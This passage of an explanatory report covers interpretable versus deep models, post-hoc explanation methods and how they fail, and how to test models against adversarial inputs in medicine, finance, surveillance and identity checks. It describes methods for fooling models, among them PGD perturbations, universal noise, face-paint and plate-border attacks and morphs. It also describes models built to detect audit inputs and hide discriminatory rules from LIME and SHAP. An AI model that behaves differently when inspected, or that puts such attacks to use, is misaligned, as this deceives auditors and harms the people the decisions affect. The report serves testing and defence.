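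The choice of fields may matter more than the choice of model. The three CORELS rules use age, sex and previous offences, which a defendant can hardly change, so publishing the rules does little to help a defendant manipulate the prediction. COMPAS has many more fields that could be filled in wrongly. Rudin notes that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73% (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Someone who deliberately entered a false answer could easily pass it off as a typing mistake.

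### How explanations of a deep network work

Suppliers can offer post-hoc explanations as a way to use a complex model and still understand it. SHAP, one of the most popular methods, divides a model's output among the features of a case. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing revenue among partners.

1. The software takes the case and a background set of other cases.
2. It chooses some of the features, keeps the person's own values for those, and fills in the rest from the background set.
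3. It runs the model on these artificial cases and averages the outputs. Call the average v(S), where S is the set of features it kept.
4. It adds one more feature, i, and repeats the calculation. The difference, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), is what feature i contributed.
5. It averages these differences over all the possible sets S.

With n features, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the result as

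φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Suppose a lender's model uses only age and income. The average approval score is 0.50. It falls to 0.30 if the software keeps only an applicant's age, to 0.40 if it keeps only the income, and to 0.10 if it keeps both. Age contributes −0.20 when it comes first and −0.30 when it comes after income, so its SHAP value is the average, −0.25. Income's SHAP value, calculated the same way, is −0.15. Together they account for the whole drop from 0.50 to 0.10. With 20 features there are over a million sets, so software often uses a sample of them.

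LIME, another common method, creates altered copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. Both methods run the model on artificial cases, some of which could never occur, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment.

For scans, the usual explanation is a heat map. Software runs the scan through the network, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score. It overlays colour on the pixels with the largest effects. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, does this calculation at the network's last convolutional layer, one of the layers that detect visual patterns, and so highlights broader regions. A heat map shows which regions affect the score most, but not how the network uses them. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which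 the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks much the same as the map for "transverse flute".

### How explanations fail

A heat map can look convincing even when it has almost nothing to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether maps changed when a trained network's weights were replaced with random ones, layer by layer. It also tested networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which left nothing true to learn. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps even after randomization had erased what the network had learned. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model.

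*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied this test to an image network designed for easier interpretation, and the maps passed because they changed. But passing shows only that a map depends on the network. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 study of seven heat-map methods on X-rays showing ten conditions. According to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, the maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease, yet some clinics already used them for quality assurance. A reviewer who trusts such a map could approve a wrong result with more confidence.

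Suppliers can also rig explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that decided purely by race or sex and hid this from both methods. A detector inside each model recognised the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate. The model then applied a harmless rule to those cases and the discriminatory rule to real people.

The researchers tried this on data about criminal defendants, communities' crime rates and German borrowers. Against LIME, a harmless feature replaced race or sex as the most important one in 91% to 100% of cases. Against SHAP, the success rate was 84% to 100% with one decoy feature, but about 70% with two. Hiding from SHAP also changed the models' outputs, which matched those of the original discriminatory models in only 75% to 91% of cases. The same trick could presumably hide a model's reliance on a field that is easy to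 falsify, or a preference for the supplier's own products. It stopped working when the detector could not distinguish artificial cases from real ones, so auditors would do better to use realistic cases.

Researchers have more recently found ways to mislead people without changing the model. Hwang and colleagues took a model that predicts income and changed only how the explanation represented age, grouping it into 12 bands. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. In some cases, age moved by as many as 20 places. Merging racial categories could also reduce the apparent importance of race to almost nothing. Analysts normally group ages, so an auditor would struggle to prove bad intent.

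*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 technique that shows auditors and affected people systematically different neighbourhoods of artificial cases. It also reports a proof that an owner can disguise an unfair model, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and never inspects the model. Researchers are developing defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025), which targets the attack by Slack and colleagues. The written reasons a language model gives for its answer are no safer. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that these reasons may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

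Explanations still have uses. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that even an explanation that doesn't reproduce a model's reasoning can help doctors understand how the model behaves and make doctor and software more accurate together. Rudin herself thinks that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed that one network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. An owner who finds such a shortcut can remove it before anyone exploits it.

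This is a good reason for an organisation to run explanations on its own model when looking for faults, but a much weaker reason to accept a supplier's explanations as proof that the model is sound. Giving out explanations freely is also risky, since someone who collects enough of them may be able to reverse engineer the model, as *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns.

### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

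Readable models and deep networks often perform almost equally well on tables of records. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could identify which of 442,067 people in a US health survey had reported a heart attack. The table gives the probability that each model ranks a random person who reported one above a random person who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

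| Model | Can people read it? | All 39 features | Without two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost, a combination of many decision trees | No | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| Multilayer perceptron, a neural network | No | 0.8927 | 0.8432 |
| TabICL, a large pre-trained network | No | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

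The two features were an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest CT scan, both of which can be consequences of the heart attack the model is supposed to identify. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, roughly 50 times the gap between the best deep network and the explainable boosting machine. A buyer who sees a high accuracy figure should therefore ask which fields produced it. In a payment system, if a model's accuracy comes from codes recorded at the same visit as the claim, it depends on what the claimant's own staff wrote.

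Deep networks look better in rankings across many datasets. *TabArena* (2025) compares models using Elo ratings, as in chess. A tuned deep network led with 1569 points, and the best combination of decision trees had 1532. On the usual Elo scale, that means the network would win about 55% of the time. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a newer deep network that beats all other models on TabArena's 51 datasets. The gap in performance could still be tiny, because Elo counts wins and ignores their size. For example, TabICL's lead of 0.001 on the heart data would count as a full win.

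Complex models do work better on some tables. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy when the answer depends on combinations of many features. This may often be true of fraud. A new bank account, a recent change of address and a shared phone number may each be innocent, and a model that adds up separate points for them could miss that together they suggest fraud.

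The evidence is thinner for images, partly because a rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a reader. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that studies with some form of explanation scored slightly higher than the rest (0.916 against 0.891 on a measure of overlap), but chance could easily produce that difference. Most of the studies with explanations used Grad-CAM, which doesn't change the network, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a readable model would lose.

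### Where each choice is defensible

A readable model is the sensible starting point for decisions that use tables of meaningful records, such as lending, benefits and most insurance claims. Rudin proposes requiring sellers of black-box models to report how accurate readable alternatives are. A buyer can ask for this in a tender without waiting for a law. The bidder should try several kinds of readable model, since Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found no consistent winner among readable methods on 79 classification datasets.

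If the deep network is more accurate, the buyer has to weigh that against the risk of gaming. Suppose it catches 80% of fraudulent claims in validation and the readable model catches 77%. The network loses its lead if weaknesses its owner can't see let through just under 4% of the fraud it would have caught, and the readable model has no such loss. But if fraudsters learn the readable model's rule and 15% of the fraud it would have caught escapes, its rate falls to about 65%. The readable model is therefore the better choice when the owner can verify the fields that matter most. When most fields are unchecked statements from people who want the money, changing the model won't help much, and the organisation should first find better evidence.

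A deep network is easier to justify when the input is scans, photographs, recordings or free text. In the Swedish breast screening trial, for example, the alternative to the network was having a second radiologist read every scan. In such cases, the buyer should compare the network with the people or simpler tools it would replace, and test it on both ordinary and deliberately manipulated cases.

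An organisation can also combine the two. An insurer could let a network measure a tumour on a scan, then apply a short written rule to that measurement and the patient's verified history to decide whether to pay for surgery. Someone could still tamper with the scan, but the insurer would know how much a false measurement could change the decision and could ask a radiologist to check cases near the rule's cut-off.

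## Testing against small deliberate changes to inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong output. The best-known examples fool deep networks that classify images, and organisations often have no readable model they could use for images instead. Anyone buying such a network therefore needs to know how to test it against these changes and how well the available defences work.

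### Why a tiny change can flip a decision

The effect is easiest to see in a model much simpler than a network. This model multiplies every value in an image by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the log-odds of disease, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue in every pixel. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, or grey levels, and the weights average 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative.

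A manipulator now moves every value by one grey level, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change pushes the total the same way:

change in log-odds = 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the model gave the original image a 5% probability of disease (log-odds of about −2.9), it gives the altered image a probability of 95% (log-odds of about +3.0), even though nobody could tell the two images apart by looking at them.

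Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, most of the effects cancel, and the log-odds typically move by about 0.015. The deliberate change moves them nearly 400 times as far because the sign of each weight determines which way its value moves.

Many deep networks, though not linear overall, consist largely of parts that are linear over short distances. Researchers generally think that adversarial examples arise from these parts, according to *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018). The gradient takes the place of a linear model's weights, showing whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the loss. A standard test attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves every value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, recalculates the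 gradient and repeats. If a value exceeds the permitted change, the software moves it back to the limit.

### Medical images

Finlayson's team built three classifiers from public data. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one detected a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in photographs of skin. Each was a ready-made network, ResNet-50, trained further on the medical images. The team attacked them with 20 steps of PGD, changing each pixel value by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 grey levels. It also tried a visible patch that could go anywhere on any image. The team developed the attacks either on the target model itself or on a separately trained network of the same design.

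| Accuracy on | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, attacker has the model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD, attacker has a similar model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, attacker has the model | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Patch, attacker has a similar model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

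Ordinary patches did less damage than adversarial ones, so covering part of the picture explains only some of the damage. When the attacker used PGD with access to the model, the classifiers were also wrong with an average confidence of 100%, so a rule that sends doubtful cases to a doctor would not have caught these errors. Giving the attacker a network of the same design as the target made the attack easier, although Finlayson and colleagues point out that most successful medical systems were built on a handful of designs.

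Those were research models from 2018, but newer and larger ones have the same weakness. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, tested seven large networks on which developers build software for reading tissue slides. They computed one fixed noise pattern using a single model and added it to new images. That model's accuracy at telling nine kinds of tissue apart fell from about 97% to 12%, close to guessing. The same pattern cut Prov-GigaPath from 96% to 49% and Virchow2 from 97% to 26%, although neither was used to make it.

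The pattern took about 13 minutes to compute on one graphics card. Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 20 grey levels, far more than in the linear example, but random noise of that size had a negligible effect. Accuracy fell less, by about 20%, on tissue images from another collection. A hospital that keeps its software secret could still be exposed if the software is built on a public foundation model that anyone can download and practise attacks on.

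Vision-language models, which answer written questions about scans, can fail just as badly. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) trained one on eight kinds of medical image. Its accuracy rose from 78% to 95.4% on ordinary images but fell from 59.5% to 26.1% under PGD attack, so the training also seems to have made it easier to fool. The paper doesn't give the size of the changes in this test, which makes the result hard to compare with others. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites a study in which changes of 0.004, about one grey level, cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI scans.

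An attacker doesn't need access to a model's gradients. In November 2026, Dietrich and McShannon attacked a network that outlines lumps in the thyroid, in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*. Their attacker could submit 500 images per case and see only the outlines the network returned. They scored how well each outline overlapped with a radiologist's, where 1 is a perfect match.

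An attack that imitated speckle, the natural grain of ultrasound, cut the average overlap from 0.76 to 0.47. A generic attack that also used 500 queries cut it only to 0.75, because it changes one pixel at a time and could reach at most 500 of the image's 65,536 pixels. A tester using only the generic method would have passed a model that was easy to break. But Dietrich and McShannon guided the speckle attack with the radiologist's correct outline, which many real attackers wouldn't have, and they tested only 31 lumps.

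Medical images are in some ways convenient to attack. Hospitals take scans in standard positions, so an altered file doesn't have to work from several angles. A hospital that sends its own images to an insurer can also edit them first. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAMD* that many medical AI products take data from other companies' equipment, which patients or hospitals connect after buying it. A fault in a glucose meter or its wireless link could let an outsider feed false readings to AI software that is itself secure.

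Deliberate changes may be easier to detect in medical images than in ordinary photographs. *LatAtk* cites research which found that medical images need smaller changes to fool a model, but that software can often spot the changes because so many lie outside the diseased area. *LatAtk* also presents an attack that concentrates on the diseased area, so buyers shouldn't count on future changes being as easy to spot.

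### Financial records

A loan application has dozens of fields instead of 150,528 values, and the applicant can't touch some of them. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) considers systems for credit, fraud and money-laundering checks. It lists repayment amounts, transaction frequencies, merchant categories, device details and self-reported income among the things that attackers can often change, and dates of birth and the age of an account among those they can't. The fields must also agree with each other. For a loan with monthly interest rate r and a term of t months,

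instalment = amount × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A lender can reject a record that breaks this formula before it reaches the model. Research often leaves out such limits. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 33 accounted for fields the attacker can't change. Only 13 also required valid formats and consistent relationships between fields.

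Leaving the limits out can make a model look either weaker or far safer than it is. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran three versions of the same attack on the same neural networks. The first ignored the limits, and the testers discarded invalid records afterwards. In the second, software repaired the record after each step, for instance by recalculating the instalment. The third also froze every field that an outsider couldn't change. The table gives the average number of valid records whose classification flipped.

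| How the test applied the rules | Loans | Online payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard invalid records at the end | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep records valid throughout | 2,071 | 93.7 | 17 |
| Keep records valid and freeze fixed fields | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13 |

The loan test set held about 26,800 records, so the first method's results suggest that almost nobody could fool the network, while the third's suggest that about one record in ten could be altered to change the network's decision. Freezing the credit bureau's data did not hinder the attacker, because the network relied so heavily on details that borrowers control. For online payments, freezing the fixed fields removed nearly all the successful attacks. A lender can use this comparison to find out which fields need independent checks.

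These counts are not estimates of fraud, because they include flips in both directions and an applicant gains nothing by turning a good application into a bad one. Zeng and colleagues also limited each change on a standardised scale, letting a numerical field move by a tenth of its standard deviation. They acknowledge that this ignores how much money or effort a change would take. A bank should set the limits in those terms. For example, a borrower may be able to overstate their income by £5,000 for free, but keeping £5,000 in an account for six months ties up money.

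How a test handles the rules can change which model comes out best. When the attack on online payments ignored the rules, the neural network held up best of three models and XGBoost, a popular combination of decision trees, did worst. Discarding the invalid records reversed the order. The researchers attacked the decision trees with repeated queries because trees have no gradient to follow.

Most of the measurements concern cards and loans. There is much less evidence about money laundering, where a tester can use the same approach but needs a different list of changes. A launderer can split a payment, delay it or send it through another account, and each of these alters several fields at once.

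### Police cameras

People who want to fool a police camera can rarely edit the image. Whatever they wear or attach to a car has to work at different distances and angles, in changing light, and after the camera has processed the picture. (Forged and synthetic faces are a separate problem for identity checks.)

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed face-paint patterns to stop ten face recognition models from matching two photographs of the same person. When image-generating software added the most effective pattern to photographs, the models' average accuracy fell to 26%. The researchers then painted the faces of 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs. Accuracy was 80% with the same pattern, 95% with a random pattern and 99.5% without paint.

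Results varied widely around the average. One older model fell to 49%, while all three models based on transformers, a newer type of network, stayed above 90%. A police force therefore can't rely on a published average and has to test the model it uses. Borsukiewicz and colleagues photographed people in good, steady light and compared faces one to one. They suggest that the paint might work better against a search across billions of identities, where it is harder to tell people apart. They also admit that covering one's face would usually be simpler, and an officer would notice the paint.

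A wrong match can harm someone who has nothing to do with the attack. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch designed without access to the model's internals. In most of the paper's example video frames, the model scored the wearer's face as more similar to unrelated people's faces than to the wearer's own.

In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) designed a printed border for number plates that leaves the whole plate visible and that they argue is legal in Texas. They had the full weights of the open-source plate reader and designed the border for one car. The border cut correct readings by 49% across all outdoor tests and by 60% in full sun. A second border made the reader report a particular false number in 14% of images. The work cost under $100, excluding the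 evaluation, and they used commercial AI coding tools to write all the code.

Digital tests again overstated the effect, showing a 72.5% cut in correct readings. At night with a camera flash, the first border instead raised correct readings by 35%, probably because it helped the software find the brightly reflecting plate. A test in only one kind of light could therefore have badly overstated or understated the effect. Kalidasu and Ganapathy did not test commercial readers or infrared cameras, so their result shows what someone could do with a stolen or public model, but not how well police readers would resist such an attack.

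Real systems also capture more than one image. Suppose a border defeats a plate reader in 60% of frames, and the camera takes six frames as the car goes by. If the failures were independent, all six would fail only about 5% of the time (0.6⁶). But they probably aren't, since the car, the border and the light stay much the same. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) recommends judging the whole surveillance process, over time and across types of sensor. For a plate reader, this means counting how many cars get past, as well as how many images the software misreads.

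### Running the test

A useful test needs four decisions, which the tester should write down before starting.

1. What may the attacker change? For a scan this could be up to 4 grey levels per value, and separately a patch of a given size. For a loan it is a list of fields with the cost of changing each one. For a camera it is what someone could wear or mount, and in what conditions.
2. What can the attacker see, and how often? They may have the weights, a similar public model, or only the decisions on a certain number of submissions.
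3. Which attacks will the tester use? At least one should suit the type of data, and at least one should take account of every defence in place.
4. What counts as a pass? A case should pass only if the system gives an acceptable answer under every attack that the tester tries.

The third decision matters because a defence can block an attack without fixing the model. For example, a filter that rounds off pixel values can leave PGD with no gradient to follow, while images that fool the model still exist. An attacker who knows about the filter can replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, or query the model instead. Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2018 that researchers had quickly broken a series of promising defences that relied on hiding gradients.

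In the thyroid study, smoothing out the noise before the network processed the image raised the overlap from 0.47 to 0.57. But Dietrich and McShannon had created the altered images before adding this defence. An attacker who could test images against the smoothing might lower the overlap further, so 0.57 is optimistic. If a defence makes random changes to each image, an attack adapted to it should use an alteration that works on average across many of those random changes.

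For the fourth decision, suppose a tester tries two attacks on 100 scans that the model normally gets right, and each attack fools it on a different 30 scans. If the attacks are reported separately, accuracy is 70% for each. But a manipulator can choose whichever attack works on their scan, so the worst-case accuracy is 40%. The spread of results also matters. The thyroid attack cut the overlap by 0.29 on average, but by 0.78 in the worst case.

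Two simple checks show whether the test works. Random noise within the same limits should do much less damage than the attack. If the tester removes the limits, accuracy should fall to nearly zero, and if it doesn't, the attack is faulty. Even a well-run test covers only the attacks that someone thought to try, which is one reason a good result can't prove that a system is safe.

### Adversarial training

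The main way to make a network itself more resistant is adversarial training. Ordinary training reduces the average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training reduces the average loss on the worst permitted version of each example:

(1/n) × [max loss(f(x₁′; w), y₁) + … + max loss(f(xₙ′; w), yₙ)]

Here each xᵢ′ can be any altered version of xᵢ that the attacker could present. Nobody can find the true maximum for a large network, so developers use PGD to find a version of each training image that the network handles badly. They adjust the weights to get that version right, then attack again because the new weights have new weak points. This raised Pramana and colleagues' training time for each kind of scan from 144 hours to 192.

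Adversarial training helps a great deal. In one test, it raised accuracy under attack from 26.1% to 82.3%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) used five sets of medical images and changes of up to 4 grey levels. Under attack, ordinary models scored 0% and adversarially trained ones scored 57% to 74%, so the trained models still got at least a quarter of the images wrong. Of the defences Zeng and colleagues tried on neural networks, adversarial training worked best on all three datasets that had rules about valid records. Clipping extreme values, a common precaution, did not reliably help.

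Adversarial training usually makes a network somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs. Networks learn faint patterns that help to identify disease but that an attacker can easily erase or imitate, and adversarial training reduces their reliance on these patterns. In the model that Pramana and colleagues trained, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 92.8% on unaltered images but rose by 56.2 percentage points on attacked ones. At those rates, adversarial training improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 4.5% of all images.

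Few hospitals would expect that much tampering. But the calculation counts all mistakes equally, while a manipulator will choose the ones that benefit them most. A known weakness may also attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. An insurer that approves surgery from images sent by the surgeon has a good case for accepting the loss of accuracy. The case is weaker for a screening programme whose staff and patients all want the right answer, because the extra errors would fall on patients whom nobody was trying to deceive.

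Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind and size of change the developers used. Pramana and colleagues trained and tested with PGD on images, and did not try attacks on the written question or attacks adapted to their defence. A buyer should therefore treat the 82.3% as the most the model might achieve against a determined attacker, and ask for the missing tests.

### Certified robustness

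Certified defences try to prove that small changes to an input won't alter the model's answer, rather than searching for changes that do. Randomised smoothing is the method that works best at scale. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small deliberate change can't much affect how often each answer comes up, because the noisy copies of the altered image are nearly the same as those of the original.

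Pramana and colleagues give a formula, adapted from a 2019 paper by Jeremy Cohen and others, for how large a change the winning answer is certain to survive:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer, and p_B is that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. R limits the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

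Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model classifies 90% of noisy copies as "benign" and 10% as "malignant". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. No change to the input shorter than 0.64 can stop "benign" from being the most common answer.

This guarantee is small for a large image. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, a change of length 0.64 moves each one by 0.64 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0017, or about 0.42 of a grey level. The one-level change in the linear example has a length of about 1.52, more than twice what the certificate covers. To cover it with the same noise, the model would have to give about 99.9% of noisy copies the same label. The noise is also very strong. Its standard deviation is half the range from black to white, so it could easily hide the small details that a radiologist looks for.

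The system has to estimate p_A from a sample and use a cautious lower bound, which makes the certificate weaker. If 1,000 copies all gave the same answer, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence would be about 99.3%. The radius would then be about 1.23, still too small to cover a change of one grey level in every pixel. With 10,000 unanimous copies the radius would reach about 1.60, but the hospital would have to run the model 10,000 times for one scan. Pramana and colleagues include smoothing in their design but publish no certified results, and they describe the computation it would need for realistic medical workloads as an open problem.

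A buyer who receives a certificate should check what it covers, because it applies to the smoothed system and not to the original model run once. It guarantees that the answer stays the same under small changes, not that the answer is right, so a model that misses a tumour can still be certified on that scan. Turning a single pixel value from black to white is a change of length 1, so the 0.64 certificate covers almost no visible patch. A slight rotation can also exceed the limit, even though the picture looks much the same. The formula is also hard to apply to loan records, because many fields are categories, and adding a small amount of noise to a category has no clear meaning.

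A robustness radius of any size does not protect against someone replacing the whole scan with another patient's. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that imaging machines should store a hash of each picture as soon as they take it. A hash is a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. An insurer could compare the hash with the file it receives to detect both a swapped scan and a one-level change, without knowing how the network works. The check would not detect a patch stuck to the camera lens, because the machine would calculate the hash from a picture that already included the patch.

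## Testing identity checks against forged faces, voices and documents

A hash can show that nobody edited a scan after the machine took it, but not that the patient scanned was the person named on the claim. To check identity, banks, benefit agencies and border forces use AI systems that judge whether a face, voice or document is genuine. Someone attacking these checks usually wants to pass as another person, or as a person who doesn't exist, unlike the volunteers who wore face paint to avoid a match.

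### What the checks measure

A bank that opens accounts online typically asks an applicant to photograph an identity document and then their own face. Software then runs three checks. The document check looks for signs of forgery, such as a wrong typeface or a missing security feature. The face match converts the face on the document and the face in the applicant's photograph into lists of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. The liveness check tests whether the camera is capturing a living person rather than a printout, a mask or a recording. Active liveness checks require the person to do something, such as turn their head, while passive ones use only the images.

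Passport gates also match the traveller's face against the photograph in the passport's chip. Voice authentication compares a caller's voice with a recording the customer made earlier. Insurers and agencies mostly check whether the names, dates and amounts in claim documents agree with each other and with the claim.

Identity checks rely on proxies for identity. Face matching measures resemblance, and a generated face can resemble a real person's. A voice-cloning model trained on recordings of a person can produce new speech with the characteristics that voice authentication compares. A language model can write case notes that agree with a false claim in every detail. Some forgers create synthetic identities, which combine real details, such as someone's tax number, with invented ones, so there may be no genuine photograph to compare with the forged one.

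A forged face can reach identity-check software in two ways. In a presentation attack, someone puts a printout, screen or mask in front of the camera. In an injection attack, software replaces the camera feed with another video. A liveness check that looks for the edge of a screen or the texture of a mask may miss an injected video, which has neither.

### The two error rates

The miss rate is the share of forgeries that a system accepts, and the false refusal rate is the share of genuine people or documents that it turns away. Suppliers' reports use many names for these rates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls them MACER and BSCER, respectively, in its ongoing test, *FATE MORPH*. Tests of liveness checks use APCER and BPCER, and the FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2024), an industry standard, uses DFAR and DFRR.

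Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 applications, of which 1,000 are forged, and its system misses 5% of the forged applications and wrongly refuses 2% of the genuine ones.

| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 forged applications | 50 | 950 |
| 999,000 genuine applications | 979,020 | 19,980 |

About 95% of the people refused (19,980 of 20,930) are genuine, because genuine applicants outnumber forgers by 999 to 1. An employee who reviews the refusals will find only about one forgery in every 22, and may get used to overruling the software.

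Allowing retries lets in more forgers but reduces the number of genuine people refused. If a forger gets five independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If all 1,000 forgers used all five tries, about 226 would get through instead of 50. A second try would cut the number of genuine people refused from 19,980 to about 400 (999,000 × 0.02²) and raise the number of successful forgers to about 98. The third, fourth and fifth tries could help only those 400 people and would let in another 128 forgers.

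Real attempts are rarely independent. Someone with a damaged card will probably fail every time, and so will a forger whose template has an obvious fault. A forger who learns from each refusal can do better than 23%.

A buyer needs both rates, measured at the same acceptance threshold. Most systems produce a score and let the owner choose the threshold, so a supplier can always improve one rate by making the other worse, for example by refusing everyone to get a miss rate of zero.

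### What independent tests have found

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial products in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, and document checks did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only two of the seven systems accepted few enough forgeries to meet the minimum standard, and only one of those also rejected few enough genuine documents. Another system rejected more than 97% of genuine documents but accepted more than 10% of forgeries, so its acceptance rate for forgeries was more than three times its rate for genuine documents.

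Liveness checks did better, but their results varied widely. DHS tested six active and 12 passive systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one passive system met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. The table applies some of the DHS error rates to the agency's million applications, assuming each system is the only check.

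| System | Miss rate | False refusal rate | Forgers accepted | Genuine people refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed document check | 13.8% | 0.6% | 138 | 5,994 |
| Paravision, passive liveness | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 17 | Under 4,995 |
| Idemia, active liveness | 3.3% | 4.8% | 33 | 47,952 |
| An unnamed active liveness check | 0% | About 6% | 0 | About 59,940 |

The system in the last row could still be fooled, despite its score of zero. If a tester makes 300 independent attacks on a system that misses 1% of attacks, there is still about a 5% chance that none succeeds (0.99³⁰⁰). A buyer should therefore ask how many attacks the tester made and of how many kinds. These were also presentation attacks, so a buyer can learn little from the results about how well the system detects injected video.

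Face matching was the most reliable part of the identity checks. Ten of 16 systems met all the minimum standards, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But false-match rates are usually measured by pairing people at random, and a fraudster with several stolen documents can pick one whose owner looks similar. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the typical system made about 11 times as many false matches between people of similar demographics as between random pairs.

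Testers should work out the chance of success for each complete route through the system and report the highest, because a forger may not have to beat every check. A forger who puts their own photograph on a false document passes the liveness check because they are alive, and the face match because the face is theirs. Only the document check in the first row can then stop them, and its miss rate is 13.8%. Multiplying that rate by the miss rate of Paravision's liveness check gives a chance of success of only about 2 in 1,000, but this applies only if the forger has to beat both checks and the two fail independently.

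### Blended passport photographs

A morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces. If a passport office accepts one, it issues a genuine passport that both people can use. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, explain that the risk is greatest where applicants supply their own photographs, and that people without much skill can make morphs with phone apps.

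A simplified calculation shows why face matching doesn't stop them. Suppose the software represents each face as a list of numbers of length 1 and measures similarity on a scale where identical faces score 1 and unrelated faces score about 0. If two people's faces have similarity s, a morph exactly halfway between them has this similarity to each:

√((1 + s) / 2)

For two unrelated people the result is about 0.71, and for two who resemble each other slightly (s = 0.3) it is about 0.81. A gate that accepts scores above 0.5 would admit both. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would stop them, but would also refuse honest travellers whose faces have changed since their passport photographs. Real morphs don't fall exactly halfway, but the problem is the same. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that over seven years leading face matchers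 have become much better at recognising people but hardly less vulnerable to morphs.

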